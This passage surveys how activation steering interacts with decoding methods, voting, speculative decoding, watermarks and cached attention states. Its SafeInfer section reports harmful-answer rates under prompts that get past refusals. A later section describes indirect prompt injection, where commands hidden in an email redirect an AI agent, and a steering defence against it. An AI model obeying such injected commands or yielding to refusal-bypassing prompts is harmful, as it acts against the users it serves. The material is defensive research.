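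ITI combined much better with instruction tuning, although instruction tuning changes the weights. Li and colleagues computed new directions for Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants made from LLaMA-7B. ITI raised Alpaca's combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%, compared with 30.5% to 42.3% for the raw model under the same cross-validation. The gains for Alpaca and Vicuna were therefore 20.8 and 10.7 points larger than the raw model's. These differences depend heavily on the raw model's result, which varied between set-ups. They shrink to about 12 and 2 points with the answers that Li and colleagues published for the raw model with ITI, which have a combined score of about 51%. ITI also reduced the share of Vicuna's answers that were informative from about 93% to 84%.

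### Written instructions

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested steering on instructions whose results a program can check. They built a vector for each instruction from pairs of prompts that were identical except that only one included the instruction. They then steered Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models, with and without the instruction in the prompt.

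For formats such as JSON or all lower case, they chose the steering strength separately for each activation. If u is the vector scaled to length 1, and m is the average of h · u over prompts that contain the instruction, the edit is

h' = h + (m − h · u) u

This moves the activation to the level along u that the instruction normally produces. If m is 5 and h · u is 1 without the instruction, the edit adds 4. With the instruction, h · u might already be 4.5, so the edit adds only 0.5. The rule therefore has a built-in negative interaction with the instruction, which is sensible because it avoids adding the same effect twice. The edit can still help alongside the instruction if the level along u drops as the answer gets longer, because it applies at every token.

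The results fit this. Without the written instruction, steering raised the share of correctly formatted answers from about 10% to about 30%. With the instruction, the models already succeeded 60% to 90% of the time. Steering noticeably improved on that in only two of the four models, and the gain was statistically significant only in Phi-3. Where steering added almost nothing to the instruction, the interaction is roughly −20 points. In some of those cases, steering may not have been applied at all, because Stolfo and colleagues left a vector out if it didn't help on validation prompts at any layer.

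The combination worked better for length, where the prompt and the vector supplied different information. A prompt can set a limit of three sentences, which a "be brief" vector can't, but the model may not follow it. When Phi-3's prompt set limits of one to five sentences, adding the general brevity vector significantly improved compliance at all five limits. The vector alone could shorten a film plot from 324 words to 23, but a user would have to find the right strength for each length by trial and error.

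Stolfo and colleagues first tried to exclude a word by steering with a vector built from instructions not to use it. This made the word more likely, evidently because mentioning a word activates it, even in a prohibition. They then built a vector for including the word and subtracted it, which reduced unwanted uses both with and without the written prohibition. In one example, the model (Gemma 2 2B or Phi-3) used "steps" despite an instruction to avoid "step", and subtracting the vector removed it.

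### A steering vector inside a contrast

Contrastive decoding needs two sets of logits, and a steering vector can change either or both. For a small vector, write s⁺ for the change in the favoured logits and s⁻ for the change in the subtracted ones. Putting these into the shared formula with contrast weight λ gives

change in the final logits = (1 + λ) s⁺ − λ s⁻

while the pure ratio gives s⁺ − s⁻. If each run that receives the vector changes by the same amount s, the results are:

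| Which run is steered | Shared formula | Pure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Both | s | 0 |
| Favoured only | (1 + λ) s | s |
| Subtracted only | −λ s | −s |

If a vector doubles a token's odds when used alone and the contrast uses λ = 1, steering both runs doubles the odds under the shared formula but has no effect on them under the pure ratio. Under the shared formula, steering only the favoured run quadruples the odds, and steering only the subtracted run halves them.

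Which row applies depends on the method. When a method contrasts a large model with a small one, their activations have different lengths, so a vector made for the large model normally steers only the favoured run. A strength tuned without the contrast will then be too high. Context-aware decoding and classifier-free guidance run one model twice, so a vector left switched on affects both runs. In proxy-tuning, a vector in the large base model changes the final logits by s whatever the weight, because that model's logits appear only once in the formula.

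A steering vector rarely has the same effect on two runs of the same model. The first expression equals s⁺ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻), so the contrast amplifies any difference between the two effects. If a vector raises a token's logit by 1 when the source document is present and by 0.5 when it isn't, the combined logit rises by 1.5 at λ = 1. Steering the favoured run can also change which tokens pass the plausibility constraint.

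These are first-order estimates, so they may not hold for large vectors.

### DoLa and SLED

DoLa applies the pure ratio to two layers of a single forward pass, so a steering vector's effect depends on where it is added. If it is added after the early layer, it affects only the final probabilities and keeps its full effect. If it is added before the early layer, it is in the residual stream when DoLa reads both layers. The part of its effect that comes from applying the output matrix directly to the vector then appears in both readings and roughly cancels, leaving only the effect it has through the layers in between.

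The cancellation would weaken some vectors more than others. When Stolfo and colleagues applied Phi-3's output matrix to their JSON vector, the highest-scoring tokens were the opening brace and "json". A vector that works mainly by promoting such tokens directly would have little effect after the cancellation.

How much of a steering vector DoLa cancels also depends on the candidate layers. For Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) used either layers 0 to 15 or layers 16 to 31. A vector added at layer 20 comes after every candidate in the lower range but only some in the upper range. DoLa chooses a new early layer for each token, so with the upper range the vector could work fully on one token and be partly cancelled on the next. Chuang and colleagues also tried always contrasting with the word embeddings, which come before any layer that could be steered. This would avoid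 the cancellation, but it scored slightly lower than ordinary DoLa on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Those scores were computed without the softmax, so the comparison is weak.

On newer models, DoLa may neither help nor hinder a steering vector much. *PruneCD* (2025) found that the early distribution in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final one. If the unit is the nat, as is usual, the early figure is almost the same as the 11.76 of a uniform distribution over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens, so dividing by the early distribution would change almost nothing.

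Self-Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED) compares the logits of early layers with the final ones to estimate what knowledge is stored in the model but missing from its output, then moves the final logits a small step towards that estimate. Because it adjusts the final logits instead of replacing them with a ratio, SLED should preserve most of a steering shift. The step size needs careful tuning. To run SLED on newer models, *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) had to update the method with help from SLED's developers and tune two settings for each model.

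The published TruthfulQA gains of ITI and DoLa can't reliably be added to estimate their joint effect, because the two papers report different baselines for the same LLaMA-7B model, 30.5% in the ITI paper and 26.9% in the DoLa paper. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that scores reported for such methods lack a common scale. The gains could also overlap if both methods correct the same answers, as ITI and worked examples seem to do.

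### SafeInfer

A direct test of steering with guided decoding comes from Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEINFER*, who wanted chat models to give fewer harmful answers. Their method has two parts:

1. They build a function vector from prompts that pair harmful questions with safe answers, and add it at layer 9 with a strength of 0.5.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on about 100 harmful answers and use it in the union formula from language model arithmetic. With M as the steered model and H as the harmful one, the formula is M − 0.99 · union(M, H).

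The second part requires training, so SafeInfer as a whole is not training-free. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to harmful answers. A negative number in the last column means that the joint reduction is smaller than the sum of the separate reductions.

| Model and prompts | Neither | Steering | Guided decoding | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain questions (average of six sets) | 29.6% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 3.1% | −8.0 |
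| Mistral, plain questions (average of six sets) | 58.9% | 55.5% | 34.9% | 31.7% | −0.1 |
| Llama 2, instruction-style prompts | 86.9% | 87.7% | 28.3% | 16.6% | +12.6 |
| Mistral, instruction-style prompts | 57.6% | 57.9% | 47.9% | 46.3% | +1.9 |
| Llama 2, the same with step-by-step reasoning | 89.1% | 88.6% | 16.9% | 14.9% | +1.4 |
| Mistral, the same with step-by-step reasoning | 41.4% | 49.3% | 36.3% | 34.9% | +9.3 |

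Guided decoding accounts for most of the reduction in harmful answers. On plain questions, adding steering to it lowered the rate by an average of only 1.2 percentage points for Llama 2 and 3.2 for Mistral. The interaction between the two methods is negative for Llama 2 largely because guided decoding leaves so few harmful answers for steering to remove. On AdvBench, one of the six question sets, Llama 2 did slightly better with guided decoding alone (1.9% against 2.7%, a difference of about two answers), although Banerjee and colleagues write that the combination did best on every set.

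With instruction-style prompts, which get past refusals more easily, steering alone did nothing useful and made Mistral worse in one case, but adding it to guided decoding helped in all four cases. Similarly, in a version of Llama 2 with edited facts, steering alone increased harmful answers on four of the six sets, but combining it with guided decoding worked best on all six.

The union formula may explain this. If a token is no more likely under H than under M, the union is M, so the formula keeps only 1% of M's log-probability and 1% of any steering shift. If the token is more likely under H, the union is H and the formula keeps the whole shift. Steering therefore counts a hundred times as much on tokens that are more likely under the harmful model, and a shift too weak to change an answer by itself could matter a great deal there. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test this explanation,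 and some of the differences are small enough to be chance.

The pair had modest side effects. Llama 2's rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 17.8% to 20.1%, and its MMLU and GSM8K scores fell by less than half a point. There are no such figures for either part alone, so it isn't clear which one causes the extra refusals.

### Steering and temperature

ITI's main results and those of Stolfo and colleagues come from greedy decoding, but most chat systems sample. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, checked whether that matters for a defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Their edit acts only when the activation goes further than usual along a direction d:

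h' = h − α · max(0, h · d − m) d

Here m is the average of h · d on harmless prompts, so the edit leaves activations with h · d below m unchanged. The edit was applied at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, on 300 prompts per setting.

| Decoding | Successful attacks, unedited | Successful attacks, edited | Normal tasks completed, unedited | Normal tasks completed, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.0% | 26.0% | 88.3% | 87.0% |
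| Temperature 0.3, top-p 0.9 | 48.4% | 27.5% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 52.1% | 29.8% | 86.5% | 85.1% |

The edit prevented about 43% of the otherwise successful attacks in every row. The reduction was 2.3 points larger at temperature 0.7 than under greedy decoding, a difference well within the margin of error. Layer 24 worked best in all three settings, so a developer could have tuned the edit under greedy decoding and then switched to sampling.

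This is expected at low temperatures, where the model usually samples the most likely token. The test covers one model, at temperatures well below those at which top-p fails.

### Why steering may weaken voting

Self-consistency relies on the observation in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) that a hard problem usually allows several lines of reasoning that reach the correct answer. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the most common answer is often right even when most of the answers are wrong.

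An intervention tuned on single answers can make voting less accurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A vote over enough samples is almost always right. Now suppose steering raises the correct share to 45% but concentrates the remaining 55% on one wrong answer. A single sample is now more likely to be right, but a vote over many samples is almost always wrong.

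Less variety among samples can also remove the benefit of voting without making it less accurate than a single sample. If each of five samples is independently right with probability 0.6 and there are only two possible answers, the majority vote is right 68% of the time. If the model instead gives the same answer all five times, and that answer is right on 60% of questions, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as one sample, but uses five times the computation.

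Sanchez and colleagues found a related trade-off in early work on classifier-free guidance, which they combined with step-by-step reasoning prompts on GSM8K and a second set of maths problems. Weak guidance increased both accuracy and the share of solutions that ended in a readable answer, but strong guidance lowered accuracy while keeping the answers readable. They also say in their abstract that guidance works alongside self-consistency, but they report no voting scores to support this.

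It does report how a small code model performs when given many attempts at each of 164 Python tasks. A task counts as solved if any attempt passes its tests. A guidance strength of 1 means no guidance.

| Temperature | 1 attempt, strength 1 | 1 attempt, strength 1.1 | 100 attempts, strength 1 | 100 attempts, strength 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.0% | 11.8% | 22.0% | 20.1% |
| 0.6 | 8.9% | 10.0% | 23.7% | 25.5% |
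| 0.8 | 7.2% | 7.8% | 29.4% | 22.5% |

Guidance always helped a single attempt, but with 100 attempts it lowered the score at two of the three temperatures. With guidance, the model failed every attempt at many tasks that it had occasionally solved without it. In a separate test on Falcon-7B, guidance reduced the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7, which is consistent with answers becoming less varied. Voting succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one, whereas the 100-attempt score requires it to appear only once. Guidance could therefore harm voting less, or even help it, if guidance mostly removes rare answers.

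In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (May 2026), Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards toxicity, sycophancy and two kinds of unfounded answers. They measured diversity by how much a set of answers compresses, since repetitive sets compress more. Diversity fell as the steering strength rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where diversity rose. Vocabulary within each answer lost less variety, so the answers became more alike without each becoming much more repetitive.

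Deshpande and colleagues did not test voting, and their sets contained answers to 100 different prompts. Voting depends on variety among repeated answers to the same prompt. A steering vector could make maths solutions share a style while their final numbers stay as varied as before. Their result is a reason to test steering with voting. A fair test would compare votes over equal numbers of steered and unsteered answers, at the same temperature and at several steering strengths, and record how often wrong answers match.

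## Do interventions still work with faster inference?

Research code usually generates one token per forward pass and processes every prompt from scratch. Software that serves many users saves time by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check, and by reusing stored computations across requests that begin with the same prompt. Drafting preserves an intervention's effect exactly if the software applies the intervention in the right place, though the intervention can reduce the gain in speed. Reusing stored computations can change the effect without raising an error.

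### How speculative decoding works

A large model's forward pass spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so processing five tokens takes little longer than processing one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this. In the version by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, each round has four steps:

1. A small model, the drafter, generates k tokens. The software records the drafter's distribution q at each position.
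2. The large model processes all k tokens in one pass, which gives its own distribution p at each position and at the next one.
3. Working from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token w with probability min(1, p(w)/q(w)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement in proportion to max(0, p − q). If it accepts all k tokens, it samples one more from p.

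A round therefore produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens. The chance of accepting a drafted token is the overlap of the two distributions:

acceptance rate = Σ min(p(w), q(w)), summing over every token w

Take a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Drafter | Large model | Large model, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Overlap with the drafter | – | 0.9 | 0.6 |

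Without steering, the drafter proposes B 40% of the time and the software accepts three quarters of those proposals, so B appears 30% of the time. The software always replaces a rejected B with A, the only token to which the large model gives a higher probability than the drafter does. This raises A's share from 50% to 60%. The output follows the large model's distribution exactly with any drafter, and a poor drafter only slows generation down. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times faster this way.

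### What steering does to the speed

The target distribution p can differ from the model's original one. Leviathan and colleagues point out that greedy decoding, truncation and temperature all amount to ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution, and the same is true of an edit to the logits or activations. The output follows the edited distribution if the software applies the edit to the large model before the acceptance test, but an edit to the drafter alone has no effect on the output distribution. The edit also has to reach every drafted position, so code that changes only the last position in each pass would miss most of them.

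In the example, steering lowers the overlap from 0.9 to 0.6. If the acceptance rate r is the same at every position, the expected number of tokens per check is

(1 − r^(k+1)) / (1 − r)

With four drafted tokens, steering reduces the average number of tokens generated per pass of the large model from 4.1 to 2.3. If a drafter's pass takes 5% as long as the large model's, generation is 3.4 times as fast as ordinary decoding before steering and 1.9 times as fast after it. Rejected tokens also waste computation, raising the total from about 1.3 times that of ordinary decoding to 2.3 times, which matters on a server with no spare capacity. The best draft length falls from 13 tokens to 4.

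These figures are calculated from invented distributions. A real vector may hardly change the probabilities at most positions and so slow inference much less. But the timing study *Speculative Decoding* found that running the large model takes up most of the time in speculative decoding and drafting only a small part, so a low acceptance rate slows inference considerably in practice.

Applying the same edit to the drafter can recover much of the speed. Suppose the steered column came from a logit edit that multiplied A's weight by a third and C's by five. The same edit changes the drafter's probabilities to about 0.16, 0.38 and 0.47, and raises the overlap to 0.925. A steering vector is harder to copy because the drafter has its own activation space and needs its own vector. That vector can be fairly crude, since the check corrects any errors.

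Some software drops the exact guarantee to run faster. Under greedy decoding, the strict rule accepts a drafted token only if it is the large model's most probable one. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) describes a looser rule in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, which accepts a token if its probability exceeds a set fraction of the top token's. In the example, the drafter proposes A. With a fraction of 0.3, the threshold is 0.15, so the software accepts A even though C is the steered model's most probable token. A looser rule can therefore weaken an intervention that the strict rule would preserve.

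A steering vector that makes a model repeat itself could seem to speed up generation, because some drafters copy text that followed the same words earlier in the context. *An Empirical Study of Speculative Decoding on Software Engineering Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents stuck in loops distort speed measurements.

### Drafting for contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding with a large and a small model already runs a small model, which can also draft tokens for speculative decoding. *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used Llama 2 7B both to draft tokens and to supply the logits subtracted from those of the 70B model. The acceptance test uses the contrastive distribution as its target. The only extra work is one more pass of the small model when every drafted token is accepted, because the additional token generated after the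 draft also needs the small model's logits.

The contrast still improved accuracy with faster inference. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the 70B model solved 28.7% with ordinary speculative decoding and 37.2% with the pure-ratio contrast. On GSM8K, accuracy with that contrast was 64.4% whether or not the small model also drafted tokens.

Yuan and colleagues calculated a speedup of 3.3 times on GSM8K from acceptance rates, rather than timing it. They assumed that a pass of the 7B model takes 5% as long as a pass of the 70B model. If it takes 10% as long, which is closer to the ratio of their sizes, the same formula gives a speedup of about 2.8 times.

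Actual timings are less favourable. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements with 8-billion-parameter models. In one, the subtracted model also drafts. In the other, EAGLE-3, a tiny network that reads the large model's activations, drafts alone, and the subtracted model runs only during the check. The table shows each arrangement's average speed with greedy decoding over four tasks, relative to contrastive decoding without drafting.

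| Large and subtracted models | λ | Subtracted model drafts | EAGLE-3 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat, its raw version | 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat, its raw version | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.72 |

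At λ = 0.5, drafting with the subtracted Qwen model made generation slower on two of the four tasks, at 0.88 and 0.82 times the speed without drafting. Drafting this way works better when the subtracted model is small relative to the large model. With a 70-billion-parameter large model and the same λ, generation averaged 1.69 times the speed without drafting.

The same experiments provide the closest thing to a measurement of what an intervention does to acceptance. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 shortened the average run of accepted tokens to these percentages of its original length:

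| Models and task | Subtracted model drafts | EAGLE-3 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | about 88% | 95% |
| Llama, MMLU | about 74% | 80% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 66% | 82% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 63% | 77% |

The subtracted model is a poor drafter when the contrast is strong because it proposes the tokens that the contrast penalises. In the MMLU timings at λ = 0.1, its runs of accepted tokens were still longer than EAGLE-3's (2.45 tokens against 1.44 for the Llama pair). However, it took about 3.5 milliseconds to draft each token, compared with 0.6 for EAGLE-3.

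Training a drafter to imitate the contrastive distribution helped little. Liu and colleagues tried this on two pairs of models and two tasks, and it gained 0.8% in one case and nothing in the other three. At 81% of positions, the two models' probabilities for the leading token differed by less than a factor of e (about 2.7), while the drafter's own errors were often large. This suggests that an existing drafter is good enough for a mild intervention, though it might not be for a steering vector that changes most next-token distributions.

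Contrast still slows a system that already uses drafting. On GSM8K, the Llama model with EAGLE-3 and no contrast ran 2.55 times as fast as contrastive decoding without drafting. Adding contrast, which means also running the subtracted model, reduced this to 1.75 times. That was still faster than the large model with neither contrast nor drafting, which ran 1.27 times as fast as the same baseline.

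### Drafters that follow the large model

Developers usually train a drafter to minimise its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the large model, which raises acceptance only indirectly. In *LK Losses*, Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues (2026) trained drafters more directly on the overlap between the drafter's and the large model's distributions, for six large models with 8 to 685 billion parameters. Runs of accepted tokens became up to 8–10% longer. Steering changes the large model's distribution, so a drafter trained on the unedited model has been trained to match the wrong one. An operator who always uses the same steering vector could train the drafter on steered output instead.

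Another approach passes information from the large model to the drafter during generation. In *Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding*, Berdoz, Rheinboldt and Wattenhofer (2026) convert activations from three layers of the large model into a steering vector after each check. Their method adds a shift computed from this vector to the drafter's feed-forward networks until the next check. This steering is meant to speed up generation and doesn't change the output distribution.

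The gain depends on how well the drafter already matched the large model. For a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model with a 160-million-parameter drafter, the average number of tokens produced per check rose from 1.88 to 2.96, and speed rose by 61%. For Llama 3.1 8B with a 1-billion-parameter drafter, the average rose only from 4.91 to 5.00, and speed did not change. Berdoz and colleagues also fine-tune the drafter, so the method isn't training-free, and much of the gain depends on this fine-tuning.

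Steering the large model changes the activations that such a drafter receives, as it does for EAGLE-3. This might help the drafter predict the steered output, but it might also make its predictions less accurate if it was trained on unsteered activations.

### Grammar masks

A grammar mask works with drafting for the same reason as other edits. Liu and colleagues note that the acceptance test always rejects a token outside the plausibility constraint, because its target probability is zero. The same is true of tokens that a grammar forbids.

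The mask for the third drafted token depends on the first two, so the parser has to advance through the draft provisionally and return to the last accepted token after a rejection. Masking the drafter as well avoids many rejections. If the grammar forbids A in the unsteered example, the large model's distribution becomes 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Its overlap with the drafter is 0.5 if the drafter is unmasked and 0.95 if it is masked. Drafting reproduces the masked distribution exactly, including the distortion that made "New Delhi" too likely.

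### Watermarks: a proved conflict

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal by which someone with a secret key can recognise a model's text. In the Gumbel-max scheme, the software uses the key to generate a pseudorandom number U(w) between 0 and 1 for every token, then picks the token with the highest value of

log U(w) / p(w)

Over many draws, each token w still appears with probability p(w), but the key determines each choice. A detector with the key can recompute the numbers and test whether the text's tokens depend on them.

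The drafter's token is now accepted only if it matches the one determined by the key. If both models use the same pseudorandom numbers, they pick the same token with probability 0.891 in the unsteered example and 0.555 in the steered one, slightly below the overlaps of 0.9 and 0.6.

Hu and Huang (2024), in *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models*, proved that no method can both reproduce the watermarked distribution exactly and reach the highest possible acceptance rate for every pair of models. They gave two algorithms, one that keeps the full watermark and one that keeps the full speed.

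Their theorem treats the watermark as either intact or lost. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, instead measure its strength as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution once the key's numbers are known and the original p. The greater the strength, the fewer tokens a detector needs. For an ideal detector and a false-alarm rate s,

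tokens needed ≈ ln(1/s) / strength

The watermark's strength can't exceed the entropy of p, and it reaches that limit when the key determines every token. The unsteered distribution in the example has an entropy of 0.90, so an ideal detector would need about 15 tokens for a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Any intervention that sharpens the distribution therefore lowers the maximum strength, and greedy decoding makes this kind of watermark impossible.

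He and colleagues then found a way to keep both maximum watermark strength and the maximum acceptance rate. Speculative decoding normally draws a fresh random number to decide whether to accept a token. They generate that number from the watermark key too, so the key again determines the final token. In their experiments, this made the watermark easier to detect at the same acceptance rate. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method no longer reproduces the particular watermarked distribution that Hu and Huang required. The strength measure assumes that the detector knows the model's true probabilities, which a real detector usually doesn't.

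### Stored attention states

The keys and values that the software stores for each token are computed from that token's activations. A vector added after layer 14 of a 36-layer model changes the keys and values in all 22 later layers, and the changes last as long as the software stores them. If a user switches the vector off after 200 tokens, later tokens still attend to 200 positions that contain its effects. Berdoz and colleagues note the same carry-over in their drafter, whose predictions depend on earlier steering vectors as well as the current one.

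This carry-over can be useful, and ActAdd depends on it because it edits only the prompt. But removing a vector completely requires recomputing the stored states in those 22 layers, and the text already written under its influence remains. Edits to the logits don't cause this problem, because the stored states depend on the chosen tokens, not on their probabilities.

Sharing a stored prompt between users is riskier. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, can reuse stored states when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. According to a thread on its forum, *Customize prefix caching*, the mechanism is built around token IDs. It would therefore not distinguish between two requests with the same system prompt but different steering vectors. If the first request steers towards German from the start of the prompt, an unsteered second request could reuse states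 that already lean towards German, so its answer would depend on which request arrived first. This is an inference from how the lookup works, not a documented failure, and a steering plug-in could prevent it.

There are three ways to avoid the mix-up:

- Start steering only after the shared prompt, so that its stored states remain unedited. This also changes the intervention, so it needs its own test.
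- Include the vector, layer and strength in the lookup, so that only identically steered requests share states.
- Turn sharing off and process every prompt in full.

According to another thread, *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*, vLLM has no public interface for editing the stored states, so users can't easily repair them. Developers who patch the engine to reach its activations often have to turn sharing off, according to a post on vLLM's blog.

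### What serving software supports

Speculative decoding is a standard feature of vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, but activation steering still needs an add-on. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that vLLM itself doesn't let users read or change internal activations. The paper's plug-in adds both abilities, and each request can set its own steering vector, layers and strength. Alan Cooney's *vLLM-Lens* can also steer requests differently within one batch, by tracking which tokens belong to which request.

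Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, describe a framework built on vLLM that can limit steering to particular tokens, positions or stages of generation. It also accepts several vectors at once and lets the user decide whether to add them or give one priority where they meet. To measure the overhead, Xu and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model with vectors of zeros, which leave the text unchanged. The table gives tokens per second for answers of up to 2,048 tokens:

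| Steering | Many requests at once | One request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,563 | 67.8 |
| One layer | 7,244 (−4%) | 58.6 (−14%) |
| All 28 layers | 7,074 (−6%) | 56.8 (−16%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 6,854 (−9%) | 52.3 (−23%) |

Adding a vector takes almost no arithmetic, so most of this overhead probably comes from the extra software steps around each layer. It should be a smaller share of total running time in a larger model. The test used vectors of zeros, which can't cause drafts to be rejected, so it didn't measure any slowdown from rejected drafts.

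Users who combine steering with these shortcuts can check for errors with greedy decoding. Under the strict acceptance rule, a steered model should write the same text with drafting on and off, apart from occasional rounding differences. Frequent differences suggest that the edit misses some drafted positions or that the engine uses a relaxed rule. To test for shared states, users can send an unsteered request to a fresh server, save the answer, and then clear the stored states, for example by restarting the server. They can then send the same prompt with steering, and then without it. The steered request has to come first after the states are cleared, because otherwise the server would reuse clean states and hide the problem. The two unsteered answers should match, apart from rounding differences.
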